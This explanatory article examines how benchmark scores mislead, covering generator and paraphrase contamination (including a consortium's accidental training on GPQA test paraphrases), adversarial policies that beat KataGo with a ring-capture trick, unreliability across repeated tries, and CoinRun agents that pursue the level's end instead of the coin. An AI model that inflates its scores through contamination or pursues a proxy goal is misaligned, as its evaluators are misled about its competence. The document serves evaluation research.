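Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the repaired tasks, all but about four. The weakest of the 11 systems tested, Claude Haiku 5.5, solved 87.2 percent. The full benchmark can therefore still identify a weak system, but it can hardly rank the best ones. A harder set of 51 tasks separates the systems better, with scores from 52.9 to 98.0 percent, but a single task changes a score by about two percentage points.

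The high scores show that agents can complete these tasks without looking up the fixes, but not how much the agents remember. The tasks still come from public projects, and closing the network doesn't remove what a model learned in training. To measure this, a tester would still have to rename the projects, as Chen and colleagues did, or use issues from after the models' training cutoffs.

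## What passing a randomized test leaves open

A system can keep its score on a randomized test and still lack the competence the test was meant to show. It may have trained on the program that made the variants, or on reworded copies of the questions. The random sample may not include the cases it gets wrong, or the generator may never vary the feature the system depends on.

### Training on the generator

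*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of more than 100 generators that produce problems for training language models by reinforcement learning. They write that generating problems this way removes concerns about memorization because no two are identical. A model trained on them can't pass by recalling a particular problem, but it can still learn the template that the problems share.

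A system may need to learn very little to pass a randomized test. GSM-Symbolic includes a problem about a child with $x$ blocks, $y$ stuffed animals, $z$ rings and a total of $t$ toys. The ranges in its template allow about 103 million combinations of numbers, but one rule solves them all: if the text mentions bouncy balls, subtract the first three numbers from the fourth.

A learner needs very few examples to find that rule. Suppose it assumes only that the answer is a weighted sum of the four numbers plus a constant:

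$$\text{answer} = ax + by + cz + dt + e.$$

Five examples are normally enough to determine the five unknowns, whose values are $a = b = c = -1$, $d = 1$ and $e = 0$. The learner then solves every new draw without knowing what the numbers stand for. If a tester instead asks how many toys the child had before the tube arrived, the rule gives 14 for the original numbers, but the correct answer is 48. Language models don't learn by solving equations this way, but practice on many draws could lead them to a similar rule.

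GSM-Symbolic is now one of Reasoning Gym's training environments. In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on it for 2,000 steps, with one problem per step, and tested the model on 1,000 newly generated problems. If the environment has the original 100 templates, each came up about 20 times in training. The chance that a given template never came up is $0.99^{2000}$, or about two in a billion, so practically every test problem came from a template used in training.

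The paper's comparison of training methods is fair because they all had the same practice on the templates. But the scores aren't comparable with those of models that never trained on the templates. Even with practice, the model trained by the standard method solved only 52 percent of the problems at the first attempt. The paper gives no score from before training, so it doesn't show how much the practice helped.

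Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured the effect of such practice on Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. One test used 250 murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark, each based on a tree of facts and deductions built by a program. The researchers trained the model on half of the mysteries, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Its score rose from 66.0 percent to 87.9 percent on that half and to 87.3 percent on the other half.

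The generalization gap was therefore almost zero, and a tester who had held out half the mysteries would have concluded that the model had become much better at solving mysteries in general. But its score on True Detective, a separate collection of detective puzzles, stayed at about 28 percent. True Detective is much harder, so a modest improvement might not show up. Still, most of what the model learned seems to have been specific to MuSR-type mysteries.

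Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On a set of logic-grid puzzles, training on exact copies of one half raised the score on the other half from 36.9 to 43.4 percent, but training on reworded copies did not help. On a set of short Python exercises, training on alternative solutions to one half raised the score on the other half from 46.4 to 53.6 percent, and the score on HumanEval, a different set of exercises, from 55.3 to 67.0 percent. Training on one benchmark can thus improve performance on another, but testing on held-out items from the first doesn't show whether it has.

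Stojanovski and colleagues also tested whether training on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems improved scores on other math benchmarks. Qwen2.5 3B rose from 48.5 to 58.2 percent on the competition problems in MATH, while Llama 3.2 3B rose only from 45.1 to 46.2 percent. On GSM8K, both gained half a point, which is well within the margin of error. The training may have raised Qwen's MATH score only by drawing out memorized answers, as training with random rewards apparently did for Qwen models.

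A generator is harder to learn by rote if it varies more than names and numbers. *Reasoning Core* (2025) criticizes libraries such as Reasoning Gym for their limited variety of data, and offers fewer but more general tasks, such as planning problems in which the program also generates the domain. Cheng and colleagues advised developers using existing templates to hold back either fresh draws or whole templates for testing. Fresh draws can reveal that a model has stored answers, but only unseen templates can reveal that it has learned a separate rule for each template.

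### Training on reworded questions

Developers usually try to remove test questions from their training data by searching for shared sequences of words, which doesn't catch reworded copies. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed how much difference such copies can make by training small models on test questions that a language model had reworded. In a GSM8K problem, for example, ducks that "lay" 16 eggs a day "produce" them instead.

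| Model | Test | Before | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval (Python exercises) | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 67.0 percent on HumanEval. In the three MMLU subjects the researchers checked, a search for ten-word sequences found none of the reworded questions. Even training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions raised the score to 80.9 percent.

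The models are now old, and for MMLU they went through the reworded test 16 times, far more exposure than would normally happen by accident. The experiment therefore shows how large the effect can be, but doesn't measure its usual size. If a tester rewords the questions for such a model, that only adds one more paraphrase, so its score probably wouldn't drop.

New numbers make a better test, provided that the training data don't contain similar variants. But Yang and colleagues found one in GSM8K's own training set. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and when he is 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. The solver must add up the father's and brother's present ages. In the training problem, Diane is 16, and at 30 she will be half Alex's age and twice Allison's. If the person is $n$ years old now and $a$ at the later date, the answer to both problems is

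$$2a + \frac{a}{2} - 2(a-n) = \frac{a}{2} + 2n,$$

or 50 for Emil and 47 for Diane. A developer who uses the training set exactly as intended has therefore trained on another draw from what is in effect the same template.

In July 2026, a German research consortium disclosed that it had mistakenly trained its language model Soofi S on paraphrased test questions. The consortium had published the model's training data, and outside readers noticed that it contained English and German paraphrases of GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), the developers had meant to include only paraphrased training questions from 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training questions, but the site that hosts it labels its test questions "train", and the developers' program relied on that label.

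Nothing in the model's progress during training indicated a problem. In the phase that included the paraphrases, its score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the test, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 percent, while its scores rose by 9.0 points on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU and by 18.3 points on HumanEval. The paraphrases came from a dataset that made up only about 0.05 percent of the training mixture for that phase. Droste and colleagues conclude that such slow inflation looks the same as a real improvement.

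Comparing Soofi S with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture but different training data, is more revealing. Soofi S scored 1.1 points higher on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and 0.2 points lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test. On GPQA-Diamond it originally scored 9.6 points higher, according to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026). The paraphrases may well account for most of that lead, but other differences in the training data could have contributed. GPQA-Diamond also has only 198 questions, so the difference has a standard error of about five points.

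The consortium removed GPQA from its results and published a corrected dataset. It now addresses the cause of the mistake by checking which part of each benchmark is meant for training. It also searches its training data for word sequences from its tests, but given what Yang and colleagues found, that search would probably have missed the GPQA paraphrases.

Paraphrases can also enter training data without anyone making them on purpose. Spiesberger and colleagues searched a 1 percent sample of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all of its fine-tuning data for equivalents of 468 programming contest problems. A language model reviewed the closest matches and classified at least one as equivalent for 77.5 percent of the problems.

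They also tested a more realistic dose than Yang and colleagues had used, by mixing 500 rewritten MuSR mysteries into 10,000 training examples. The model solved 66.4 percent of the mysteries that had rewritten versions in the mixture and 54.4 percent of the rest, which made up half the set. A model trained on 10,000 clean examples solved 50.0 percent of the whole set, and the difference between 54.4 and 50.0 percent could easily be due to chance. At this dose, there is much stronger evidence that rewritten copies help with the same problems than that they help with others.

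### Rare failures and KataGo

Even a test that the developers have never seen can miss a serious weakness if it draws its cases at random. Let $f(s)$ be the probability that a system fails from starting condition $s$, and let $P(s)$ be the probability that the test draws $s$. A randomized test estimates the average

$$\sum_s P(s)\,f(s),$$

whereas worst-case testing looks for the largest value of $f(s)$, however rarely that case occurs. If a system always fails on a share $p$ of the draws and never on the rest, then $n$ random draws miss every failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. For failures on one draw in 100,000, a test with 10,000 draws has about a 90 percent chance of finding none.

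An opponent can make such a case happen in every game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, players place stones to surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. The researchers trained an opposing program, the adversary, only on games against fixed versions of KataGo. During training, the adversary could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves.

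The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions. The protected version was nearly as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it. An adversary trained against the protected version exploited another weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring.

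This second adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead. It still won 95.7 percent when KataGo examined up to 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It won 72 percent against the original KataGo with 10 million positions per move. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. Human experts learned its strategy and used it to beat KataGo and other top programs without a computer's help.

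These losses don't mean that KataGo had memorized its games. It plays extremely well in a huge range of positions it has never encountered, but it misjudges one type of position that rarely arises unless an opponent aims for it. Balogh and Jelasity's chess model showed a milder version of the same effect, making illegal moves in far more games when its opponent tried to cause them.

Later defences have not fully removed the weakness. Wang and colleagues report that it persisted in versions of KataGo trained against their attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tried three defences: training on hand-built positions of this type, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring trick.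 Testing a defence therefore requires training a new adversary against it, because success against the old one shows only that the defence blocks that attack.

How much this matters depends on who chooses the starting conditions. The average is the more relevant measure for someone who uses KataGo to analyse ordinary games. But it could be badly misleading for a program that blocks fraudulent payments, because attackers can keep looking for a case that gets through and then repeat it.

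### Correct once and correct every time

An average score can also hide ordinary unreliability, even without an opponent. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. They built the questions from ones that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

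As with the strict scoring rule in *VAR-MATH*, this drop can occur without memorization. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get five answers in a row right about 86 percent of the time.

The types of error also suggest a cause other than memorization. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with text. A model that miscounts the objects in a picture may get the count right on the next try, or when the picture changes slightly. Its answers then vary because its perception is unreliable, and removing test questions from its training data would not fix that. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and don't show how badly it can do.

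### The moved coin

In CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, the coin is always at the far right. An agent that has learned to fetch the coin and one that has learned to run to the right end therefore earn the same reward on every level. Adding more levels doesn't distinguish them, because the generator never puts the coin anywhere else.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which researchers trained agents on the usual levels and then placed the coin at random. The agents still ran competently to the end of the level but often missed the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment, in which the agent also typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level. "Goal" here means only the outcome an agent's behaviour tends to bring about.

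The agents had not memorized their levels. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent trained on 100,000 levels, far more than agents had needed to close the generalization gap in Cobbe and colleagues' original study. Its ability to jump over obstacles and avoid enemies should carry over to any new level from the generator. Such an agent would score high on a test of new levels, and the score would accurately measure how well it reaches the right-hand end. A tester would have to move the coin to discover that the agent isn't looking for it.

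A little variety in training can correct the problem. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels, and agents missed it less often as the share of such levels grew. Shah and colleagues placed coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of each training level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in new levels. But the developer has to know which feature to vary. The developer can look for candidates by listing everything that stays the same in all the generated levels, then changing each item in turn to see whether the agent still does what it should.
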